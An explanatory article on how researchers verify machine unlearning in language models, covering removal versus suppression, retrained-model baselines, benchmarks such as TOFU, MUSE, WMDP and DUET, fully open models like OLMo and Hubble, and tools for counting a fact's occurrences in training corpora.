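# Verifying machine unlearning against known training exposure

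## What it takes to check that a model has forgotten something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge or text, without retraining it from scratch. Engineers and policymakers have discussed it since about 2016, at first as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data-protection law, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues recount in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge in AI systems have since added to the demand. Checking the result is difficult, largely because most developers of language models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can hardly tell what there was to remove.

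### Training and unlearning in outline

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together give a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller collection of text, such as questions with good answers. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. No part of the weights corresponds to a single document the way a database row can, so nobody can look up a document in the weights and delete it.

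Most of these methods therefore train the model a little further, with a different goal. The operator supplies a *forget set*, the examples to be removed, and a *retain set*, the examples used to preserve other knowledge. The model's *utility* is its remaining performance on material not targeted for removal. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) measures utility on a third set, independent of the other two. Measuring utility matters because a model that produces gibberish also fails every question about the forget set, and only its utility score shows that it has lost other abilities too.

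### Three aims under one name

"Unlearning" can refer to different requests, and a method can satisfy one while failing the others. A publisher whose licence has lapsed may want its articles to have no further influence on a model. A biosecurity team may want a fact removed, regardless of where the model learned it. A company facing customer complaints may only need the model to stop saying something.

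If other newspapers reported the same events, a model that retains nothing from the publisher's articles will still know the news, and the publisher has no grounds for complaint. Removing a document can also require more than stopping the model from revealing its contents. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model could refuse every question in that collection and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. Under the first aim, unlearning must also remove any extra skill the model would have lacked without the collection.

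The second aim has no clear boundary. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France must also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. The training data do not settle this, so somebody has to decide. Deleting the sources does not guarantee forgetting either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can still generate a particular phone number after every text containing it has been removed from the corpus, because the model has learned how phone numbers look in general.

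A filter on the model's output can meet the third aim without changing the weights. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the first aim and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. They concede that exposure is the main risk in many products, so reliably withholding the information is enough there. They object to evaluations that test only whether a model withholds information, then report the result as removal. The broad use of the term is too common to reverse, but their objection about evidence holds whatever the methods are called.

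Surveys make similar distinctions. *SoK* (2025) divides methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and presents suppression as the pragmatic choice because full erasure is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades methods by their outcome instead. At the lowest level, the model doesn't reveal the knowledge under ordinary prompts, but the weights may still contain it. At the next, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still present. At the highest, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain it. The survey puts most gradient-based methods, which train the model further, at the lowest level.

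### The retrained model and its price

The first aim has an exact standard. A *retrained model* is one that the developer trains from the start on D \ F, the training data D without the forget set F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different weights, and the standard has to compare probability distributions. Yoon and colleagues define unlearning as exact if, for every choice of D and F, the weights that the method produces follow the same distribution as the weights from training on D \ F.

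Large models rarely allow that, so most work relaxes the demand to

Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of distance between the two distributions and τ a tolerance fixed in advance. The distance may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour on a set of prompts. One strict version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any one record. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes,

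Pr[unlearned in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ near zero, an observer could hardly tell which of the two models was in front of them.

This standard settles some disputes about what counts as failure. A retrained model may still answer a question about the forget set correctly because a duplicate or paraphrase survived in D \ F. It may also give a confident wrong answer because the evidence for the right one was removed. A faithful unlearning method should reproduce both behaviours, even though doing so would lower its score on a metric that rewards the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set.

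Retraining a model without the data is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. It estimates the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 of those days, and a developer who wanted to drop one web page from the corpus would have to repeat them. Bogen and colleagues add that thousands of people might each make such a request. Batching the requests would reduce the number of runs, but a developer who received many requests would still need many runs.

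Some exact methods require less computation than full retraining. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes SISA training, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. Deleting data then requires retraining only the sub-models that used it. The developer has to plan for this before training begins, so the method can't be applied to a model already trained without it.

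Retraining is more feasible for small models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists 530 hours on A100 chips, an older type, to train a model with 70 million parameters and 5,700 hours for one with a billion. Sixteen of these chips would finish the larger job in about fifteen days. A university group could manage that once or twice, so direct comparison with a retrained model is realistic mainly at this scale. For larger models, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training, if the researchers state what it does and does not approximate.

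### Four claims, followed through one fact

A finding that a model has forgotten something rests on four claims:

1. The text was in the training data.
2. The model learned the fact from that text.
3. The unlearning method removed it.
4. It does not come back.

In an invented case, a local-history website states that the marine biologist Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen. Aldersund asks the developer of a language model to remove the page from the model, and the developer runs an unlearning method with the page as the forget set. When asked where Aldersund grew up, the model now outputs "I don't know", and the developer declares the unlearning a success.

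If the page never reached the training corpus, the model could not have answered the question before unlearning either, and the developer has credited the method with a removal that never happened. If the corpus also contained copies of the page from three other sites, but the forget set held only the original, the model might still answer "Bergen" after unlearning. A verifier would then report that the method had failed, when the problem was an incomplete forget set.

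Without the training data, an outsider can try to infer whether a text was in it, usually from the probability the model assigns to the text. These membership tests fail on texts that appear only once, where they would be most useful. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tried four of them on a model after planting texts in its training data a known number of times. For texts planted once, the tests scored between 0.52 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For texts planted 256 times, most scores were at or near 1. The tests therefore can't reliably detect a page like the one about Aldersund, which a corpus might contain once.

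Even if the page was in the corpus, the model may not have learned the fact. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them, because later training had erased them. Models also learn some details of a document and miss others, so a model may learn a person's occupation but not the e-mail address beside it. If the Aldersund page appeared only early in training, the developer has again tried to remove something that was no longer there.

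A correct answer can mislead as well. The name is Norwegian and Bergen is a large Norwegian city, so a model might guess Bergen without having trained on the page. A tester could mistake that guess for knowledge of the page before unlearning, or for a failure to forget it afterwards. The invented biographies that Wei and colleagues planted include long random identifiers, which avoid this problem because no model could plausibly guess them.

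Even if the model did learn the fact from the page, the reply "I don't know" is weak evidence for the third claim, because the method may only have taught the model to give that reply to one kind of question. Krishnan and colleagues saw this in small models that they trained on fictitious biographies. After they taught the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain people, the models still completed the matching sentences in the biographies with at least 98% accuracy. In the invented case, the model might still complete "Henrik Aldersund grew up in" with "Bergen", and a verifier who asked only the direct question would then wrongly certify that the fact had been removed.

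The fourth claim concerns later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning it for another purpose or quantizing it (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which each of these brought back material that had seemed forgotten. If the model answers "Bergen" again after fine-tuning on unrelated Norwegian texts, some trace of the fact probably survived, although the model could again be guessing. But if one of the new texts mentions where Aldersund grew up, the model has learned the fact again, and it would be wrong to call the original removal a failure. Giving a retrained model the same further training helps distinguish relearned facts from surviving ones, because anything the retrained model also picks up cannot be a remnant.

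### Models with public training data

Checking the first two claims requires a *fully open model*, one whose weights, training data and training code are all public. For many models called "open", only the weights are public. Most work on checking unlearning against known exposure uses three model families with public training data.

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, and its training corpus is Dolma. Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B with version 1.7 of Dolma, and found that facts which are frequent in the corpus are harder to remove. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), Mosbach says the team chose OLMo because it performed well enough for a loss of utility to show, and because the public corpus let them estimate how often each fact occurred. The post is Ai2's own publicity, but the second reason still holds, because counting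 a fact's occurrences requires a corpus that researchers can search.

The newer Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, come with checkpoints from every stage of training, the training code, the logs and the data. Ettinger and colleagues publish both a data pool, which is the cleaned source material (9 trillion tokens for pretraining), and a data mix of about 6 trillion tokens, which is what the developers trained on. An exposure count, the number of times a text or fact occurred in the training data, has to come from the mix, which may repeat documents from the pool. It also has to cover the stages after pretraining, which were a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage of long documents and then fine-tuning, each with its own published data. An outside catalogue, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, confirms that the base model's training data are public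 and their use documented. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five fully open base models that can be retrained with little compute, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with intermediate checkpoints and training code.

Pythia is an older suite of models in a range of sizes from the research group EleutherAI. The models were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from varied sources, and the smaller ones are small enough for a university to retrain. The suite has public checkpoints, and the Pile is randomly divided into training and test text. Researchers can therefore compare passages the models trained on with similar passages they did not, without differences in date or subject confusing the results.

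OLMo and Pythia let a verifier look up what was in the training data. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues planted texts in the data themselves. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. Each *standard* model has a *perturbed* twin whose training data also contained the planted book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these repetition counts for the smaller collections of texts. To keep the counts accurate, they first searched the corpus for documents that matched the planted texts and removed 7,540 of them. They publish the models, checkpoints, data, configuration, and training and evaluation code.

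The standard twin is almost a ready-made retrained model. But it was trained on none of the planted text, so it matches the definition exactly only when the forget set is everything the team planted. The whole suite took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and its largest corpus is still a thirtieth the size of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, a commercial model Meta released in 2024.

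## Evaluations that cannot confirm what the model had learned

Most published tests of unlearning use models whose training data only the developer has seen. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers have worked around this. For the benchmarks TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune a model on new text and then try to remove that text. For WMDP and RWKU, they take a finished model and infer from its answers what it knows.

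All four benchmarks date from 2024, and later work still relies on them. Dorna and colleagues built their software library around TOFU, MUSE and WMDP because these were the most cited and used. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses TOFU to select and compare methods.

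### Teaching a model what it will have to forget

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* by having OpenAI's GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then used unlearning methods to try to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, no pretraining corpus should contain them. The models' exposure to the data is also known exactly, because fine-tuning made five passes over it. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

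Their simplest measure, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer repeats in the same order. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B. The model scored 0.36 before it had encountered the authors, probably because the answers repeat much of the question. One reference answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that replaced the last two words with "Romance" would score 0.8 despite getting the genre wrong.

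Maini and colleagues therefore also compute a truth ratio for each question:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length)

For each question about a fictitious author, *TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs* divides the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of the right one, adjusting each for length. The wrong answers use the same sentence pattern as the right one. A low ratio means that the model favours the right answer, even if it no longer gives that answer when asked. The paper computes these ratios for the unlearned model and for a model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. It then compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and calls the resulting p-value *forget quality*. A value below 0.05 indicates a detectable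 difference between the models. When two authors were removed from Llama-2-7B, none of the four unlearning methods scored above 0.01. A high score would have been weaker evidence than these low ones, because two authors supply only 40 questions and a test that small can miss a real difference.

TOFU establishes what the model saw and where it learned it, but not whether the result applies to anything the model learned in pretraining. The invented authors were the last thing the TOFU models learned. A method that succeeds on them may not remove Henrik Aldersund's page, which appeared once among trillions of tokens, long before the end of training. *SoK* adds that fine-tuned models are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on other material erodes what a model learned earlier. Some of the knowledge lost from the forget set may come from that rather than from the unlearning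 method. Training the same model on unrelated text for the same number of steps would show how much.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text instead. One forget set consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, about 0.8 million tokens, and the other is the Harry Potter series. They test whether the unlearned model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the text, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. Three further criteria concern utility, larger forget sets and repeated requests. For the outsider's test they use the formula

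PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model,

where AUC is the score of a membership test that tries to separate the forget set from similar unseen text. A value far from zero in either direction is bad. If unlearning makes the forgotten text abnormally improbable, that also reveals that the text was once in the training data. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried, only one avoided severe leakage.

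A model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels may not come from the novels themselves. Summaries and discussions of them are widespread, and Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* that a model may know the plot from Wikipedia or social media. MUSE's retain set for the books comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki. A model that never saw the novels could still name Harry's aunt, and a tester who expected unlearning to remove every answer about the books would wrongly count that as a failure. The news articles are less affected by this problem.

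### Inferring knowledge from right answers

WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers test a model on them before and after unlearning, and count the method as effective if accuracy falls towards chance. They don't fine-tune the model beforehand, so any knowledge it has comes from its ordinary training. That makes the test more realistic than TOFU, but nobody has shown which texts the model learned the answers from, or whether it learned them from a text at all.

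A model can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, give the example of a question about how a writer's father influenced her books on leadership. The options are that he discourages her from writing, focuses solely on technical skills, provides practical examples of leadership, or has no influence. A model could easily pick the third without having read anything about either person. They argue that accuracy may therefore stay above chance even after complete removal.

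Guessing also inflates the starting score. On a test with four options per question, a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 50% on average, and a third of its right answers would be lucky guesses. A verifier could then credit a method with removing facts the model never knew. A verifier could also make the opposite mistake and overlook knowledge the model still has. *SoK* cites work in which models failed to produce a supposedly forgotten answer but still gave it a high probability.

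RWKU tests unlearning on 200 famous people. It uses direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and nine kinds of adversarial prompt meant to draw out answers the model would otherwise withhold, and it also tests whether the model keeps neighbouring knowledge. The model has almost certainly seen texts about people this famous, but RWKU supplies no corpus of source texts to remove, and without the corpus nobody can say how many texts the model saw or which ones. If a method removed knowledge of one politician but failed on another, a researcher might blame the method's settings when the actual cause was that the second politician appeared a hundred times more often in the training data.

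### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, tested whether the two kinds of knowledge respond differently to unlearning. Their benchmark, DUET (Dual Unlearning Evaluation across Training Stages), starts from 57,000 facts in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They turned each fact into a question and kept only the most popular answer if several were right. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B the questions and kept the 28,600 facts for which its answer was close enough in meaning to the right one. The facts cover 25 topics, and about a third concern cities.

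They measure a fact's popularity by adding up the Wikipedia sitelinks of the two things it connects. Sitelinks are links from a Wikidata entry to the Wikipedia articles on the same subject. To check the measure, they asked a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rate how prominent the facts were, and report about 80% agreement. But the measure reflects how famous the two things are more than how often texts state the fact. The fact that Cayenne is in France scores 2,445, slightly more than the 2,435 for the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, although presumably far more texts state the second.

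The filter for prior knowledge is also loose. It accepted the facts that cowpunk is a kind of punk music and that Thomas Bramwell Welch founded Welch's, although the first question contains the answer and the second contains the surname. When Borisiuk and colleagues had another language model grade Llama's answers to the least popular city questions before any unlearning, Llama's accuracy was only 0.58. The model apparently did not reliably know many of the facts that the filter accepted.

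Borisiuk and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B as Meta released it with a copy that they fine-tuned on all 28,600 facts. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tried to remove the most popular or the least popular 5% of the city facts, 482 in each case. Their three methods were gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set; gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on a retain set; and negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent. The table gives their scores at one learning rate (the size of each training step). Scores after unlearning are shown as the range across the three methods.

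| Model and facts removed | ROUGE-L on forget set, before → after | Graded accuracy on forget set, before → after | ROUGE-L on retain set, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, rare | 0.69 → 0.45–0.48 | 0.58 → 0.35–0.37 | 0.87 → 0.72–0.79 |
| As released, popular | 0.77 → 0.91–0.92 | 0.92 → 0.79–0.82 | 0.87 → 0.86–0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.99 → 0.35–0.76 | 0.77 → 0.51–0.57 | 0.99 → 0.93–0.99 |
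| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.94 → 0.21–0.36 | 0.86 → 0.25–0.28 | 0.99 → 0.73–0.85 |

After unlearning, the released model still answered most of the popular questions correctly and did much worse on the rare ones. The fine-tuned copy did better on the rare questions than on the popular ones. A smaller test across several topics showed the same reversal. A researcher with only the fine-tuned copy would have concluded that popular facts are easier to remove at this learning rate, but they were harder to remove from the released model. At lower learning rates, popular facts resisted removal in the fine-tuned copy too.

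Oddly, ROUGE-L on popular facts rose in the released model. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret this as relearning, in which the unlearning steps act as extra training on familiar facts. But graded accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points in the same runs, so the answers may have moved closer to the reference wording while fewer were right. They also tested Google's Gemma-7B, where the score on popular facts fell from 0.70 to between 0.03 and 0.43. A third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, behaved more like Llama.

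They recommend fine-tuning on the facts before unlearning, because it makes the process more stable and, by their estimate, leaves 10 to 50% more of the other knowledge intact. At the learning rate in the table, that advantage holds only for rare facts, and it also depends on the fine-tuning method. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, NPO at the same learning rate left the score on popular facts almost unchanged at 0.997.

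DUET is also limited as a comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge. Its filter kept only facts that Llama already showed some knowledge of, so fine-tuning mostly repeated what the model had learned. The experiment therefore compares facts from pretraining with the same facts after recent fine-tuning on them. Facts learned only in fine-tuning, as in TOFU, might behave differently from either. Meta also does not publish Llama's training data, so DUET uses sitelinks as a proxy for exposure counts throughout.

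### An open model with a fine-tuned forget set

Using a model with public training data does not solve the problem by itself. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public unlearning competition, on OLMo models with 7 and 1 billion parameters. It drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organizers chose OLMo partly because its open training data would allow further analysis. One competing team agreed in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that this made OLMo a good choice.

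The organizers then fine-tuned both models to memorize 1,387 documents, half of them to forget and half to retain. Some were short stories and others were biographies of invented people with made-up phone numbers and addresses, all written by another language model. The remaining 589 were real Wikipedia biographies that the organizers took from Dolma, so OLMo was trained on them in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The competition's metrics cannot separate the two exposures, and none accounts for how often a biography occurred in Dolma.

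The organizers kept some of the documents private because participants could otherwise train the public OLMo model on the retain documents alone and score highly. That model would be a proper retrained model for the stories and invented biographies, but not for the real biographies, which were in its pretraining data. A method that only undid the fine-tuning could score equally well, and an observer might then wrongly believe that the method had removed Wikipedia pages from a pretrained model.

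To test pretraining exposure, the organizers would have had to skip the fine-tuning, count the copies of each biography in Dolma and show that OLMo could reproduce it or answer questions about it. OLMo probably couldn't have done this for many of the biographies, which is a practical reason for fine-tuning the model on them first.

The competition also included a membership test on the real biographies, scored as 1 − 2·|AUC − 0.5|. ZJUKLAB, which placed second on the larger model, did best of the top five teams at removing answers and text, with 0.944 out of 1, but scored only 0.048 on membership. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was still in the weights. But an AUC of 0.024 gives the same score as one of 0.976, and it would mean that the model assigned the biographies abnormally low probability. This is the over-unlearning that Lee and colleagues describe,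 which reveals past exposure but does not show that the content survived.

### The case for fine-tuned benchmarks

Supporters of fine-tuned benchmarks can reply that only these benchmarks make it practical to compare an unlearned model with one never trained on the forget set. Repeating pretraining to produce that second model is almost unaffordable. With a fine-tuned benchmark, a researcher starts from the same pretrained weights and repeats a short round of fine-tuning without the forget set. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two A6000 graphics cards, and anyone can now download such reference models for their benchmark, TOFU.

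Reference models can change which method looks best. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using a combined score where higher means less remaining knowledge of the forgotten authors. Gradient difference scored 0.97, far above the rest. The reference model, which had never seen those authors, scored 0.31, so gradient difference had overshot and left a model that behaved abnormally on them. SimNPO scored 0.32, close to the reference, and came first when the ranking also included privacy and utility.

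The comparison is exact only if the base model had learned nothing relevant beforehand. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) cautions that TOFU's reference model may be an imperfect standard because of information leaking in through GPT-4's text. Maini and colleagues had seen a related problem in an early draft, where GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "whispers" and "echoes". They reduced it by fixing each author's birthplace, genre and other attributes in advance. Any remaining pattern should help the unlearned model and the reference model about equally, since both were trained on the retained authors.

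Miao and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning data is the realistic target, because companies adapt open models to private records, while pretraining data is generally public and rarely leads to deletion requests. This argument fits a hospital that has trained a model on patient files, but it fits less well for Aldersund, whose page was public, or for copyright disputes. Lee and colleagues cite lawsuits over training data, including one against OpenAI, as a reason for their work.

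Known exposure also lets researchers evaluate the metrics themselves. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with knowledge of a set of TOFU authors and 30 without it, then checked how well each metric told the two groups apart. In pairs with one model from each group, the truth ratio ranked the two correctly 95% of the time and ROUGE 79% of the time. All 60 were versions of the same billion-parameter Llama model, and the first 30 had learned about the authors in fine-tuning. A metric that does well here therefore still needs to be checked on facts learned in pretraining.

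## Finding and counting a fact's appearances in the training data

Before testing whether a method can remove a fact learned in pretraining, a verifier has to find the fact in the corpus. The prominence of the fact's subject in other sources is a poor guide to how often the fact appears there. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29, on a logarithmic scale, between how often entities (people, places and other named things) occur in the Dolma pretraining corpus and how often they occur in Wikidata. The Wikipedia sitelinks that Borisiuk and colleagues used to rank facts may be no better a guide.

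To count a fact's appearances, the verifier chooses the fact, chooses strings that stand for it, finds the corpus the developer used for the version of the model being tested, and counts the strings there. The verifier then adjusts the count for repeated passes over the same text and for training after pretraining.

### Counting a string of any length

Search tools for corpora of this size match text rather than meaning, so the verifier needs specific strings to search for. For the invented fact that Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen, the verifier could search for the whole sentence, his name, or his name near "Bergen".

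Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, sort the corpus in advance. They use a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Their toy example is the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes:

| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
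|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | c |
| aabaca | 1 | none |
| abaca | 2 | a |
| aca | 4 | b |
| baca | 3 | a |
| ca | 5 | a |

Suffixes that begin with the same string are always next to each other. To count "a", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, here the first and fourth, so the count is four. It finds each boundary by checking the middle row, discarding the half that cannot contain the boundary, and repeating. For a trillion rows, this takes about 40 checks. The length of the query has little effect on the search time. Liu and colleagues measured about 20 milliseconds or less for strings of up to 1,000 tokens.

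A verifier can also add or subtract counts from separate indexes. For example, they can index the forget set on its own and subtract its counts from those of the whole corpus to find how many occurrences would remain in a retrained model's training data.

The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 18 terabytes for version 1.7 of Dolma. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saves space with a different structure, the FM-index. The FM-index stores the text in the order of the table's right-hand column, which compresses well, and keeps only every 32nd starting position. To count "ba", the program takes the four rows that begin with "a" and counts those preceded by "b", which gives one. For a longer string, it continues leftwards one letter at a time.

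This index is 44% the size of the corpus and 7% the size of a standard suffix array, but its queries are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for short strings and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters. Xu and colleagues indexed the Pile, DCLM and three recent web crawls, 46 terabytes in total.

Infini-gram and infini-gram mini can give different counts for the same string. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation of infini-gram's online service, infini-gram finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. It can therefore miss a name that the tokenizer splits differently after a bracket or quotation mark. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by searching raw bytes, but its count for "Bergen" also includes "Bergenfield", a town in New Jersey.

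### Tracing an answer back to documents

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a model's answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, leaving out any that run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. It keeps those made of the least common tokens, about one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more, and ranks them by relevance. The process takes about 4.5 seconds.

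OLMoTrace returns documents that match parts of the model's answer, not a count of the fact's appearances. The documents may contain wordings of the fact that the verifier had not thought to search for. They do not show where the model learned the fact, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the answer. For example, if the model answers that Aldersund grew up in Bergen, the matching text might be only "grew up in Bergen", taken from pages about ten other people.

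### Counting names that appear together

Writers can state a fact in many ways, but most versions name both things it connects, so a co-occurrence count measures how often the two names appear near each other. In infini-gram, the query "Henrik Aldersund AND Bergen" counts places where the two strings are at most 100 tokens apart. The user can raise this limit to 1,000 and add other names with OR.

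Krishnan and colleagues counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared within a 200-token span in Dolma, then sorted the facts into frequency buckets. A wider span catches more pages that give a person's name in the title and the home town ten sentences later, but it also counts more cases where the two terms are unrelated.

Co-occurrence counts can also be unreliable for common names. If a string has more than 50,000 matches, the online service by default estimates the count from a random 50,000 of the documents containing it. The estimate can be zero even for ordinary combinations, such as the documentation's example, "birds AND oil". Each response includes whether its count is approximate. In infini-gram's *Python Package*, which researchers run on their own computers, the 50,000 threshold can be raised with no fixed maximum.

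In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead counted single names across the whole pretraining mix of OLMo 2. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which combines a long list of names into one search structure and finds them all in a single reading of the corpus. The algorithm needs no index, but adding a name later requires another reading. They took the names from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and from a catalogue of academic concepts, and compared frequent names with names that occur exactly once.

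The number of times a name occurs in the corpus is only a rough upper limit on the exposure count of a fact about the person or thing named. Every sentence that uses the name to state the fact adds at least one to the name's count, but a name that occurs a million times might appear with the fact in half of those places or in none.

Entity linking handles variant names by matching each mention to a database entry, so "H. Aldersund" and "Henrik Aldersund" count as one person, while two people with the same name count separately. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes linking 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, in about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. *LMEnt* (2025) argues that such counts estimate a fact's frequency more accurately than string matching does. But a linker can only recognize entities in its database, and private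 people usually aren't in one.

### A corpus of five documents

The following invented corpus shows how much these counts can differ for the single fact that Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen. The fourth document is Norwegian for "The marine researcher Aldersund grew up in Bergen."

| Document | Occurrences of "Henrik Aldersund" | That name within 100 tokens of "Bergen" | Sentences stating the fact |
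|---|---|---|---|
| "Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen. He studies corals." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Henrik Aldersund speaks in Oslo on Friday. The next meeting is in Bergen." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "H. Aldersund spent his childhood in Bergen, near the harbour." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Havforskeren Aldersund vokste opp i Bergen." | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Henrik Aldersund: Corals of the North Sea. Henrik Aldersund: Life in Cold Water." | 2 | 0 | 0 |
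| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

A search for the exact sentence "Henrik Aldersund grew up in Bergen" finds only one occurrence. The co-occurrence count includes the conference announcement and misses two of the three real statements, so its total of two is close to the true figure of three only because these errors partly cancel. Searching for "Aldersund" alone gives six occurrences, four of them near "Bergen". Those four are the three statements and the announcement. In a real corpus, the matches would also include passages about Aldersund's relatives.

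### From occurrences to exposures

The number of statements in the corpus equals the exposure count only if the model trained on everything exactly once. In general,

exposure count = Σ (passes over a stage's data × occurrences in that data),

where the sum runs over all stages of training. Suppose the developer makes two passes over the five documents and then three passes over a fine-tuning set with one question and answer about Aldersund's childhood. The model has then seen the fact 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 times.

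Public indexes can miss repetitions. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Liu and colleagues indexed 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion from the later mid-training stage, and 1.6 billion from post-training, which includes fine-tuning. They left out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a page from one of those sources counts once even though the model trained on it in both stages.

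The count for an intermediate checkpoint should include only the text the model had been trained on by then. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories this way in the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, adding together variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States". This requires knowing the order in which the developer fed in the documents, as well as their contents.

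### Errors in the counts

A count that misses aliases can make a common fact look rare. Krishnan and colleagues found only 128 co-occurrences of William Shakespeare and "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", so they classified his authorship of the play as a low-frequency fact. Most writers call the play *Othello*, so the fact must appear far more often in the corpus. If an unlearning method then failed to remove it, a researcher might wrongly conclude that some rare facts are unusually hard to remove.

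Chance co-occurrence, by contrast, inflates counts. The same data contain more pairs of Ireland and Dublin (20.9 million) than of France and Paris (18.4 million). Many of these pairs probably come from addresses or news reports that don't say that either city is a capital. A pair may also reflect a different relation from the one in the question. For the question of which studio produced the film *Easy A*, the dataset lists the answer as "Will Gluck", with 2,092 co-occurrences. Gluck directed the film, so many of those texts presumably state that instead.

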